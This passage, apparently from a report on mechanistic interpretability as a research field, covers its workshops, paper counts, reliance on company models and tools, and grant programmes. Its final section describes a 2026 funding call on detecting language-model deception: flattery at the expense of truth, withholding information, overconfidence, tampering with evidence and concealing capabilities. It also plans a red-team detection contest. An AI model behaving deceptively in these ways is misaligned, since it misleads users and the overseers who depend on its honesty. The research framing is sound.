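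Researchers also continued to choose mostly small models as common test cases. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (2025), uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These were chosen to cover a range of sizes and abilities and to include models the field already knew well, though the paper notes that GPT-2 small may work differently from larger models. The largest of the four has about a fiftieth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. Many teams must have enough computing power to run a benchmark, so this choice does not show what individual groups study. But it gives them a reason to keep using small models, because results on those are the easiest to compare.

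Barez and colleagues still listed scalability among the field's open problems in November 2026. Hardware is part of that problem, and NDIF has greatly reduced it for researchers in the United States who want to run a short experiment on a 70-billion-weight model. But larger models also take more work to interpret. Wang and colleagues had to work out what 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads did, partly by inspecting them one at a time. If the same share of heads mattered in Llama 3.1 70B, researchers would have more than 900 to explain.

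## Workshops and conference papers, 2024 to 2026

The first peer-reviewed meeting devoted to mechanistic interpretability was a one-day workshop at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. By the third workshop, in July 2026, submissions had grown more than fivefold, and researchers had started separate meetings for New England and for computer vision. The main conferences also accepted more papers on the subject, though in 2025 these were still only about one in 200 of the papers they accepted.

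### Vienna, July 2024

Five of the seven organisers came from universities. Fazl Barez was at Oxford, Mor Geva at Tel Aviv and Max Tegmark at MIT, while Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin were doctoral students at Berkeley. Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind by then, and Atticus Geiger ran his non-profit group. The organisers wrote on the workshop's ICML page that people in industry and academia were following separate threads of research, with slightly different notation and terms, and that they wanted to bring the two together. Bau gave the first talk, Olah gave the last one remotely, and Saphra joined the panel discussion.

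The organisers asked for new techniques, studies of particular circuits, rigorous negative results, software, datasets, tutorials and position papers. A researcher who found that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not help could therefore submit that result. The organisers acknowledged the criticism that the field relied on cherry-picked toy tasks. They asked for cases where mechanistic methods beat strong alternatives, including linear probes and fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples), in a "fair fight" on a real problem. One such problem was stopping prompts that get round a model's safety training. However, reviewers were to judge papers partly on novelty, which can count against a careful test of an old idea.

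The workshop accepted 93 of its 143 submissions, or 65%. BlackboxNLP had accepted 70% the year before. The review was fairly light, since reviewers did not have to read the appendices, where machine learning researchers often put additional checks.

The first prize, $1,000, went to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Kiho Park and colleagues in Victor Veitch's group. Earlier research had represented a contrast such as male and female as a direction, found by subtracting "king" from "queen" and similar pairs. "Animal" has no natural opposite to subtract. Park and colleagues instead looked for a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ whose product with a word's output vector is the same positive number for every animal and zero for every other word. (The output vectors are the columns of the model's output matrix $W_U$, after a rescaling that puts unrelated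 concepts at right angles.) Such a vector has a definite length as well as a direction, so one concept can be subtracted from another. They proved that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The step from "animal" to "mammal" makes the model favour mammals over other animals without changing how strongly it favours animals in general. The researchers tested this on Google's Gemma model and mostly found the predicted right angles. They used more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies.

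The right angles alone are weak evidence, because unrelated words could produce them too. Random vectors in such a large space are nearly at right angles to each other. If all the word vectors were exactly at right angles and had equal length, the average of any group of words would be at right angles to the difference between that average and the average of any part of the group. A more informative result was that a category's vector, estimated from some of its words, also picked out the others.

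The second prize went to InversionView, from Michael Hahn's group at Saarland. The other three prize papers examined the field's methods. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* introduced statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour and contains no unnecessary parts. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, by Aaron Mueller, pointed out that if either of two components is enough to produce an answer, changing them one at a time will miss both. The backup heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit had caused a similar problem. The last was the project that tested SAEs on models of Othello and chess.

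### From 143 submissions to 801

The second workshop took place at NeurIPS in December 2025. NeurIPS lists twelve organisers, five of whom had also organised the first. Sarah Wiegreffe, Saphra's co-author on *Mechanistic?*, was one of the new organisers. According to a newsletter from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), the organisers welcomed any paper that helped researchers understand networks from their internal states. This criterion is close to the broad technical meaning of "mechanistic", and it would admit papers on probing.

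In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the third workshop, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno reported past attendance of more than 600 people. A large number helped their case, but this is the only attendance figure for the series. They also promised a debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches to the field.

Neu and Paquette (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they chose 44 of 247 workshop proposals. They first cut the list to about 70, any of which they thought would have made a great workshop. They then compared proposals on similar topics and decided case by case whether to bring back an earlier workshop or give a new group a place. One of those chosen was the third mechanistic interpretability workshop, held in Seoul in July 2026.

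These are the figures that organisers have reported for the main series and for two other meetings discussed below:

| Meeting | Submissions | Accepted | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, July 2024 | 143 | 93 | – |
| BlackboxNLP, November 2025 | 99 | 57 | – |
| NeurIPS, December 2025 | 320 | – | over 600 |
| ICML, July 2026 | 801 | – | – |
| New England, August 2026 | over 100 | – | nearly 300 |

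ICML gave the Seoul workshop space for about 200 posters. The programme chairs accepted other good papers as virtual posters rather than reject them for lack of room. They also doubted that all of the growth was healthy. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), the chairs Andy Arditi, Iván Arcuschin and Andrew Lee write that they often read an abstract three times and still could not tell what it claimed.

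Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 190), which accounts for more than a quarter of the total growth. One person was first author on six submissions. The chairs ran every paper and review through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which its maker let them use for free. It flagged much more text in 2026 than in earlier years, particularly in papers by single authors and by people who submitted several.

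Pangram assesses only writing style, so a high score does not show that an AI did the research, and some authors use AI to improve their English. Still, over 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged, while rejected papers had much more. The papers rejected without review scored high partly because the chairs had used Pangram to pick out suspicious abstracts. They had also used a second program to look for invented references. One of the chairs then read each flagged paper, and they rejected 59 with incomprehensible abstracts or blatantly invented references.

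AI-written reviews may be a bigger problem for a workshop whose purpose is expert criticism. In 2026, Pangram flagged the whole text of 17% of reviews as AI-written. Arditi and colleagues found 24 heavily AI-written papers with both a clearly AI-written review and a clearly human one. Scores were 1.38 points higher on average in the AI-written reviews. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, such reviews make it easier for heavily AI-written papers, which most need scrutiny, to be accepted.

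The next NeurIPS workshops run from 11 to 13 December 2026 in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, and none of the accepted workshops has "mechanistic interpretability" in its title. The published list covers only accepted proposals, so it does not show whether anyone proposed another workshop in the series.

Two of the accepted workshops cover many of the same topics. Sridhar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) are organising *Interpretability as a Science* in Sydney, with about 50 papers. The presenting authors include Geva, Belinkov, Mueller, Saphra and Wattenberg. Bai, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) are running *Interpretability for Discovery*, a workshop in Atlanta on finding new knowledge inside AI models. The researchers therefore still have workshops at the conference, under broader names.

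### Regional and specialist meetings

The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI) has met every August since 2024. NEMI (2025) was at Northeastern, with posters on subjects such as how language models plan ahead and whether the image generator FLUX knows what it is writing. Boston University hosted the third meeting, NEMI (2026), which five of the university's students organised with a senior committee that included Mueller and Saphra. The organisers particularly encouraged submissions from graduate students at universities in the region.

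Nearly 300 people came to the 2026 meeting, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). That is about half the attendance at the NeurIPS workshop the previous December, although this meeting was not part of a larger conference. Most of the universities named are a short train ride apart, but some people travelled from California, Britain and the Netherlands. Speakers discussed several times whether interpretability is a science and what it could offer other sciences. Goodfire, the interpretability company that Fel joined, was one of two sponsors.

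Researchers who study images organised their own workshop at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, in June 2025. They argued in a funding appeal on Manifund, *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, that most interpretability research was moving to language models and leaving a gap in the understanding of vision. The organisers included Gandelsman, Philip Torr of Oxford and Tamar Rott Shaham, who also sat on NEMI's senior committee.

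BlackboxNLP grew more slowly than the newer workshops. It received 66 submissions in 2023 and 99 in 2025, when it met in Suzhou, China. ACL's *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025) reports that the organisers accepted 28 full papers, 26 short abstracts and three entries connected with a competition. Mechanistic interpretability was first on their list of topics. One of the few talks was about Circuit-Tracer, software for finding circuits made of features, and two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. Saphra and Wiegreffe had complained a year earlier that mechanistic researchers rarely came. One talk does not prove that attendance had changed, but the workshop was clearly open to their methods.

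The Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) at UCLA scheduled a week on interpretability from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The organisers included the prominent mathematician Terence Tao, Been Kim of Google DeepMind, Marina Meila of the University of Waterloo and Alexander Oldenziel of the funder Coefficient Giving. IPAM's announcement, *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026), warns that even an untrained network can yield convincing but meaningless explanations. The organisers wanted participants to work on formal definitions of the field's goals and on the limits of what anyone can interpret, questions that workshops built around short papers and posters leave little time for.

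### Counting papers at the main conferences

The best count of main-conference papers is in Khanbayov and Kurban's *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). They sorted 80,814 papers that ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2017 and 2025. A program picked out the phrases closest in meaning to each paper's title and keywords, then merged variants of the same term. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

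| Year | Papers on mechanistic interpretability | All accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose nearly eightfold in two years. The conferences grew by almost two-thirds, so the subject's share of papers rose by a factor of nearly five. It remained a small topic in 2025, when the same conferences accepted 216 papers labelled "reasoning" and about 1,296 labelled "large language models".

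Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who also searched Scopus, found 23 publications for 2024 in Web of Science. That is far fewer than the 100 papers counted for 2025, mostly because the figures are for different years. The 2024 figure from the count that found those 100 papers is 27. It is close to 23 partly by luck, because the two counts cover different publications.

Web of Science includes journals from every discipline, but searching it for the field's name misses similar work under other names, a problem Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call exclusion. The opposite problem, which they call broadness, is that searches return unrelated papers because scientists in other fields also look for mechanisms. Their searches of PubMed, a medical database, mostly found studies like one that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of a brain cancer. Their Scopus search found more papers because it included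 preprints, but they had to add "machine learning" to the search to keep out unrelated ones.

Khanbayov and Kurban avoid most of the broadness problem by counting only papers at AI conferences. But they leave out journals, workshops and EMNLP, the large natural language processing conference that hosts BlackboxNLP. They also leave out Findings, where the ACL conferences publish papers that reviewers considered sound but did not select for the main programme. Their count can also miss relevant papers because a paper on SAEs may use only that label. They count a paper from the Vienna workshop, which had 93, only if a main conference also accepted it.

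Some of the increase may come from relabelling, since academics had reasons to adopt the name for work they already did. But this probably does not explain all of it, because papers under the older and broader label "interpretability" also increased, peaking at 4.4 times their 2022 level. The counts also do not show whether reviewers became friendlier to the subject, since fast enough growth in submissions could produce the same rise at a steady acceptance rate. Determining that would also require the number of rejected papers.

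Khanbayov and Kurban expect 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They base this on early signs that a topic is about to surge, such as rapid growth and a presence at several conferences. When they applied the same signs to data from 2022, only 19 of the 71 topics they flagged later tripled, though this was twice the rate for all topics.

### Review without formal publication

All three workshops in the main series were non-archival, which let them review papers quickly. Authors waited 25 days for a decision in 2024 and five weeks in 2026, while Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* took more than two years to get through journal review. A four-page paper is also easier for a beginner to write than a full conference paper. Workshop papers can still reach the main conferences, as Park and colleagues' prize-winning paper did at ICLR in 2025.

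Authors had to submit through OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review. In 2024, submissions were open for only 17 days, and people without an institutional email address could wait up to two weeks for an account. This could hinder newcomers, many of whom had learned the subject outside universities.

The rules on presenting work twice became looser. In 2024 the organisers turned away papers that a conference had already accepted. In 2026, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), they welcomed papers from ICML's main programme and papers under review at NeurIPS. The change puts finished work in front of the people best able to criticise it. But finished papers compete with unpublished ones for about 200 poster spaces, and anyone who adds the number of workshop papers to the number of conference papers will count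 some research twice.

Databases such as Web of Science do not index non-archival papers as they do conference papers, and a hiring committee has less reason to trust a meeting that accepts most submissions. Workshop organisers can offer archival publication instead. CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025) lists workshop papers with page numbers in the conference's proceedings, and BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) lets authors choose between archival and non-archival submission. Archival papers count for more on a CV, but their authors usually cannot submit the same results to a larger conference afterwards.

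The workshops also have trouble holding authors responsible for weak submissions, because a rejected paper normally stays anonymous. Arditi and colleagues suggest publishing every submission with its authors' names once review is over, as ICLR already does. This might deter people from submitting papers they had not read. It could also discourage beginners with honest but half-finished projects, who have the most to gain from a short paper and a quick review.

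## Reliance on models and tools released by companies, 2019 to 2026

Much academic work on mechanistic interpretability depends on models and tools released by companies. Park and colleagues, for example, tested their prize-winning theory of concepts on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. A researcher needs a model's weights, and may also need its training data, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) already trained on it, and software for examining its internals. Universities and nonprofits make some of these, but companies supply most of the popular models and the largest collections of SAEs.

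### Open weights and open training data

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Meta's Llama followed in February 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma came soon after. OpenAI released open weights again in August 2025 with gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads one of these models can probe it, patch it or edit its weights, and can keep a copy that never changes. A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5 that an earlier study compared, so nobody can repeat that study.

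In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Two of his examples of open source, Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), come from nonprofits and include checkpoints, the copies saved during training that researchers need to study how mechanisms form. Few well-known models are this open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none met the training data requirements in the standard definition of open source.

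To train its own language model, a university would need about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Eight H200 GPUs, as in NDIF's largest machine, might together perform 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, about 40% of their top speed.

| Model or tool | Maker | Operations | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model the size of GPT-2 small, on 10 billion tokens | OpenAI made the original | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 40 minutes |
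| Pythia 12B | EleutherAI | 2 × 10²² | 11 weeks |
| Gemma Scope (SAEs for Gemma 2) | Google | 6 × 10²² | over 7 months |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 4 × 10²³ | 4 years |
| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 4 × 10²⁵ | 375 years |

The estimates leave out failed runs, staff and data preparation. Even so, a university could train its own equivalent of GPT-2 small in an afternoon, using public data and saving as many checkpoints as it wanted. Researchers who still use OpenAI's version probably do so because earlier papers did. For larger models, cost is enough to explain why researchers rely on the ones companies release.

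### What Gemma Scope took to make

Training a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes fairly little compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes training one with about 131,000 features on eight of Google's older TPU chips. Each step processed 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, so training on 8 billion tokens would take just over a day.

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind (2024) trained SAEs at three points in each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. It did the same for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and also covered a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, many of them probably duplicates. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, there are more than 2,000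 SAEs. Google DeepMind estimated that all this took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B.

Storage was a bigger obstacle than it appears from the table. Gemma 2 9B represents each token in its residual stream as 3,584 numbers. At four bytes per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 115 terabytes for one layer. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, enough to fill more than 1,100 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once. The drives also had to be fast, because training one SAE on the 9B model at full speed required reading more than a gigabyte per second. A well-equipped university might be able to get eight GPUs for seven months, but it would have more trouble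 getting the storage and the engineers.

Google released the SAEs under a licence that lets anyone use and adapt them if they give credit. A student can download one for a particular layer, run a prompt through Gemma, see which features become active, and strengthen or suppress them. According to the references in *Group-SAE* (2024), the paper appeared in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, an academic workshop that mechanistic researchers had once avoided.

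No one seems to have published a count of the academic papers built on Gemma Scope. Counting citations would overstate the number, because many papers cite it only as background. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write that the quality of the research using the first release encouraged them to make a successor. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), mentions studies of hallucination, of secret information stored in a model, and of safer training. These examples show that researchers used Gemma Scope, but not how much research would have been impossible without it.

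Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, in both base and chat versions. It required about 110 petabytes of storage, five times as much as the first release. It also includes transcoders and tools that follow a feature across several layers.

Groups other than Google also supply tools. A team led by Fudan University trained 256 SAEs and transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B for *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), in two sizes at four points in each of the 32 layers. The team used public text and released its training code, partly to save other groups from repeating the work. Alibaba released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion weights.

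### Software for looking inside

Individuals and small groups have had more influence on software than on models. Nanda wrote the first version of TransformerLens in 2022 as an independent researcher, borrowing ideas from Anthropic's internal system, Garçon. The library loads many open models in a standard form and lets a researcher record or replace almost any activation. A university could write such a program itself, since the work mainly requires programmers' time.

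In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library for drawing attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which features were active on one prompt and how strongly each influenced later features and the model's answer. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia, its website for exploring SAEs and similar tools, so people can use the library without programming.

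*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes how the model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model's graph suggests that it first identifies the state as Texas. Suppressing the features for Texas changes the answer to "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a feature for California changes it to "Sacramento". Lin calls this strong evidence for the proposed steps, though not proof. A student who repeats the experiment on Gemma 2 2B needs Google's model, Google's transcoders, Anthropic's method and Decode's website.

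Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, none of which is a university, then worked together to improve the method. Four teams divided up the training and testing of eleven kinds of transcoder, work that Lin thought would have been slower and more burdensome for one team.

Interpretability software is also getting cheaper to write. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) say in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool with the best AI models often takes a few dollars and a good prompt. Universities therefore depend less on companies for interpretability code, although they may now pay those companies for the AI that writes it.

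### What the suppliers' choices affect

Ready-made tools attract research to particular models. Neuronpedia's circuit tracer could draw graphs for Qwen3 4B only after Anthropic's fellows had trained transcoders for it. MIB, the shared benchmark, includes Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, both of which had full sets of SAEs by then. But suppliers also prefer to build tools for models that people already study. The Fudan team described Llama 3.1 8B as widely used before they trained anything on it. Separating the two effects would require comparing the number of papers on Gemma 2 before and after August 2024 with the number on similar models that had no SAEs.

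There is better evidence that training choices affect what researchers find. McDougall and colleagues penalised features that were active too often, and a strong enough penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. The absence of such features from these SAEs is therefore not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks them. Gemma Scope 2 also used a newer training method to reduce a known flaw of the first release, in which a specific feature replaces a more general one on some inputs where the general one should be active. That flaw may have affected papers based on the first release.

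Two suppliers of SAEs have reached conflicting results with similar methods. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing activations with an SAE's approximation harmed the model's predictions most in the residual stream, and suggested that errors there matter more because all later layers depend on it. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3. But *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, found that attention outputs suffered most, and gave the plausible explanation that attention is more closely tied to context. The teams used different models and text, and read the attention output at slightly different points, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Researchers who had only Google's SAEs could easily have taken the first result for a general fact about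 language models.

Outsiders can test released SAEs, but can't always compare them under the same conditions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 44 SAEs from Google, OpenAI and the Fudan team on the same public text, along with six from Alibaba's Qwen-Scope. These groups prepare activations differently before training, and Alibaba filters out very large ones without stating the threshold.

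Companies that supply models and tools can also influence which questions researchers study. McDougall and colleagues list problems they hope outsiders will work on, such as finding out why a model behaves strangely, and say they are less excited about new designs for SAEs. They also ask for practical tasks on which SAEs can be compared with simpler methods, so the list is hardly self-serving. Still, a doctoral student has a reason to choose a topic that fits the free tools.

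Missing training data is a firmer limit. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models cannot support mechanistic research at all and that open weights are only sometimes enough. With open weights, researchers can explain how a finished model completes the sentence about Mary and John, but they cannot find out whether it learned a fact from one document or ten thousand. For OLMo, they can investigate this with OLMoTrace, a method in Barez and colleagues' survey that finds passages in the model's output that also appear word for word in its training text. Nobody outside Google can do the same for Gemma. An outsider also could not reproduce Gemma Scope exactly, even with enough money, because Google trained it on text of the kind used for Gemma that it did not release.

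### How far open models lag behind

Outside researchers cannot examine the internals of the strongest models. Anthropic has trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, but academics have to take its findings about that model largely on trust. A common reply is that open models are similar enough to these models for findings about them to matter.

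Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open and closed models in days. He takes an open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

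Most other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates six to seven months for cybersecurity alone. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten months on tests with private data. Open models may therefore be worse than their scores on public tests suggest, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar questions.

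Even the longest of these estimates is under a year, so the reply is convincing for the best open models. But academics mostly study much smaller ones. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, 40 times as many as the largest model that Gemma Scope 2 covers. At two bytes per weight, it would need about twice the memory of NDIF's largest machine. Tools also take time to appear. Google released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after Gemma 3, for example. The models that academics have good tools for are therefore much more than Raschka's 93 days behind the best closed models. Only the companies can check whether a mechanism found in Gemma also exists in Claude or GPT-6.

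### Independent models and tools

Some public and nonprofit groups have reduced researchers' dependence on companies. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national language model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. This gives researchers another model whose training they can study, at a scale few universities could afford alone.

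Smaller teams can train SAEs for the layers they need. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained them for two Qwen3 models with a free library's default settings and a public dataset from EleutherAI. EleutherAI also provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders on few GPUs. These transcoders follow features through several layers. *Group-SAE* saves computing power by training one SAE for a group of layers instead of one for each layer.

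These projects make the tools more independent of companies than the models are, since Alibaba still decides what to disclose about how it trained Qwen3. Researchers can avoid that problem by training SAEs on an open-source model with the model's own training text, as Cunningham and colleagues did with small Pythia models in 2023. Universities may need such alternatives because Google's interest could fade. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team behind the suite said it had already made basic SAE research a lower priority.

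## Grants from governments and foundations, 2022 to 2026

Universities need outside money to hire postdocs, support doctoral students and train their own interpretability tools. Much of their outside funding for mechanistic interpretability has come from foundations concerned about the risks of advanced AI. These grants have been far smaller than the $9 million NSF promised for NDIF, but the foundations have been more specific about what they want researchers to study.

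### Olah's criteria and the first awards

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for research on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Anyone, including academics, could apply for up to $1 million over up to two years. *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021) was the part of the call about the inner workings of neural networks. Bergal and Beckstead ran the programme, but Chris Olah, who named the field, wrote this part and so set the terms for some of the field's first university funding.

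Olah argued that testing can catch only the failures people expect. Programmers find unexpected problems in ordinary software by reading the code, and he wanted researchers to translate a network's weights into algorithms that auditors could read in the same way. Applicants had to work on widely used kinds of network, with methods that could find computations nobody had anticipated. Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a model to a looser account of the whole.

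He acknowledged that much work remained. He estimated that researchers had reverse engineered about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, and that the largest circuit they had worked out covered about 50,000 weights. He did not ask applicants to show that their methods beat simpler ones at a practical task. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a reader agreed with the call for proposals and put even more emphasis on understanding a tiny part of a network in extreme detail.

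Open Philanthropy made awards totaling $14,459,002 in April 2022, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. By March 2024 it had raised the total to $15,700,072 and listed 23 recipients, nearly all at universities. Five were listed under interpretability: David Bau at Northeastern, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto. The list does not give individual amounts.

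Later grants to individual groups did come with amounts:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Northeastern (Bau) | $562,128 over two years | Interpreting large language models |
| September 2023 | Northeastern (Bau's lab) | $116,072 | A postdoc position for Samuel Marks |
| January 2024 | Harvard (Wattenberg and Viégas) | $1,000,000 over two years | How models represent their users and themselves |
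| 2024 | Northeastern (Bau) | $1,095,017 over two years | Interpreting large language models |
| April 2025 | Stanford (Potts) | $743,500 | AI interpretability |

Bau's lab did best, with Open Philanthropy renewing its support within months of the first awards and then nearly doubling the amount (Open Philanthropy, 2024). Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* covers the position for Marks. Open Philanthropy's Harvard grant also covered research on controlling models. Its date comes from *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records. Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the money for Stanford as a gift, and Longterm Wiki gives the month.

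The five grants add up to about $3.5 million, well under half of what NSF promised for NDIF. The total excludes both the recipients' shares of the 2022 awards and a two-year, $737,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to Atticus Geiger's non-profit group for research, open course materials and mentoring.

### Harder tests in 2025

Three years after the first awards, Open Philanthropy issued a *Request for Proposals* (2025), planning to spend about $40 million in five months on 21 areas of technical safety research. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could include start-up money for a new professor's lab. Seven of the areas concerned the transparency of models, but only one of these was among the funder's favourites. That area applied "white-box" methods, which draw on a model's weights or activations, to realistic tasks such as steering a model or finding inputs that make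 it misbehave.

Researchers had found few cases in which methods that use a model's internals beat "black-box" methods, which need no knowledge of them. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, therefore made comparison with the strongest black-box method a condition of eligibility in that area. For instance, someone who wanted to steer a model by altering its activations would also have to try prompting and fine-tuning it. Research that explained why current techniques fail was also welcome.

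Open Philanthropy also wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Applicants in that area had to name the SAE weakness they meant to address, and small changes that improved an established score were less likely to be funded. Basic research remained eligible. In the guide, Open Philanthropy invited people to build benchmarks for interpretability and to reverse engineer more small networks, citing Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition as a success.

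Open Philanthropy set a high bar for proposals to design more transparent kinds of model. It thought the idea had attracted more interest than its prospects justified, and admitted that its staff might not be able to identify the useful proposals. It also acknowledged that its whole list favoured areas its evaluators knew. There is no breakdown of how much of the $40 million went to interpretability. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical safety team's grants for 2025 at more than $150 million, but that total covers all areas and kinds of recipient.

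### Schmidt Sciences' call of 2026

In March 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit that former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded in 2024, opened a pilot programme to fund interpretability research. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years, and a one-year project could request the full $1 million. Universities, national laboratories and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply by 26 May. Successful applicants could take money for computing or use the funder's own machines.

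The subject was deception by language models, which Schmidt Sciences defined as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true, or as the best action. The full list of behaviours includes leaving out information the model knows the user needs, overstating its confidence, flattering the user at the expense of the truth, and tampering with evidence.

To meet the funder's aim, projects also had to outperform methods without access to the model's weights. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a chatbot agrees, even though it answers "Canberra" to a neutral question. A probe might detect from the activations that the model represents the user's claim as false. But a researcher could also catch the model by asking the neutral question in a new conversation, or by having a second model check the transcript, so the probe would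 have to do better than these methods.

This test is demanding because the definition of deception depends on what the model represents. Researchers need evidence of that which is independent of the detector, or they will have no right answers to score the detector against. The neutral question provides this evidence in the Canberra case, but it would be much harder to find for a model that conceals what it can do. Schmidt Sciences considered probes trained on labelled examples the best current method for detecting deception, so newer methods have to improve on a tool from the older NLP analysis tradition.

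The call also covered steering models towards the truth, and practical uses of either kind of method, such as a display that warns users when a chatbot may be misleading them. On steering, Schmidt Sciences said it was interested in negative results, specifically evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability. It also said that signs of meaningful progress might lead it to invest far more in the area, which gives researchers some reason to hope for positive results.

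Schmidt Sciences also excluded work on how to train SAEs unless the researchers measured its effect on monitoring or steering. It excluded several other subjects unless they had an explicit link to deception, including predicting how models generalise, using interpretability for scientific discovery, and general tools for auditing AI. The circuit for the Mary sentence and the account of addition on a circle would both have been ineligible because neither has a clear application to deception. Most of Park and colleagues' prize-winning work on the geometry of concepts would also have been ineligible.

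Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a planned competition in which red teams set problems and blue teams try to detect deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what that behaviour is. This would be stricter than most published tests, in which the same researchers choose the behaviour, the method and the comparison.

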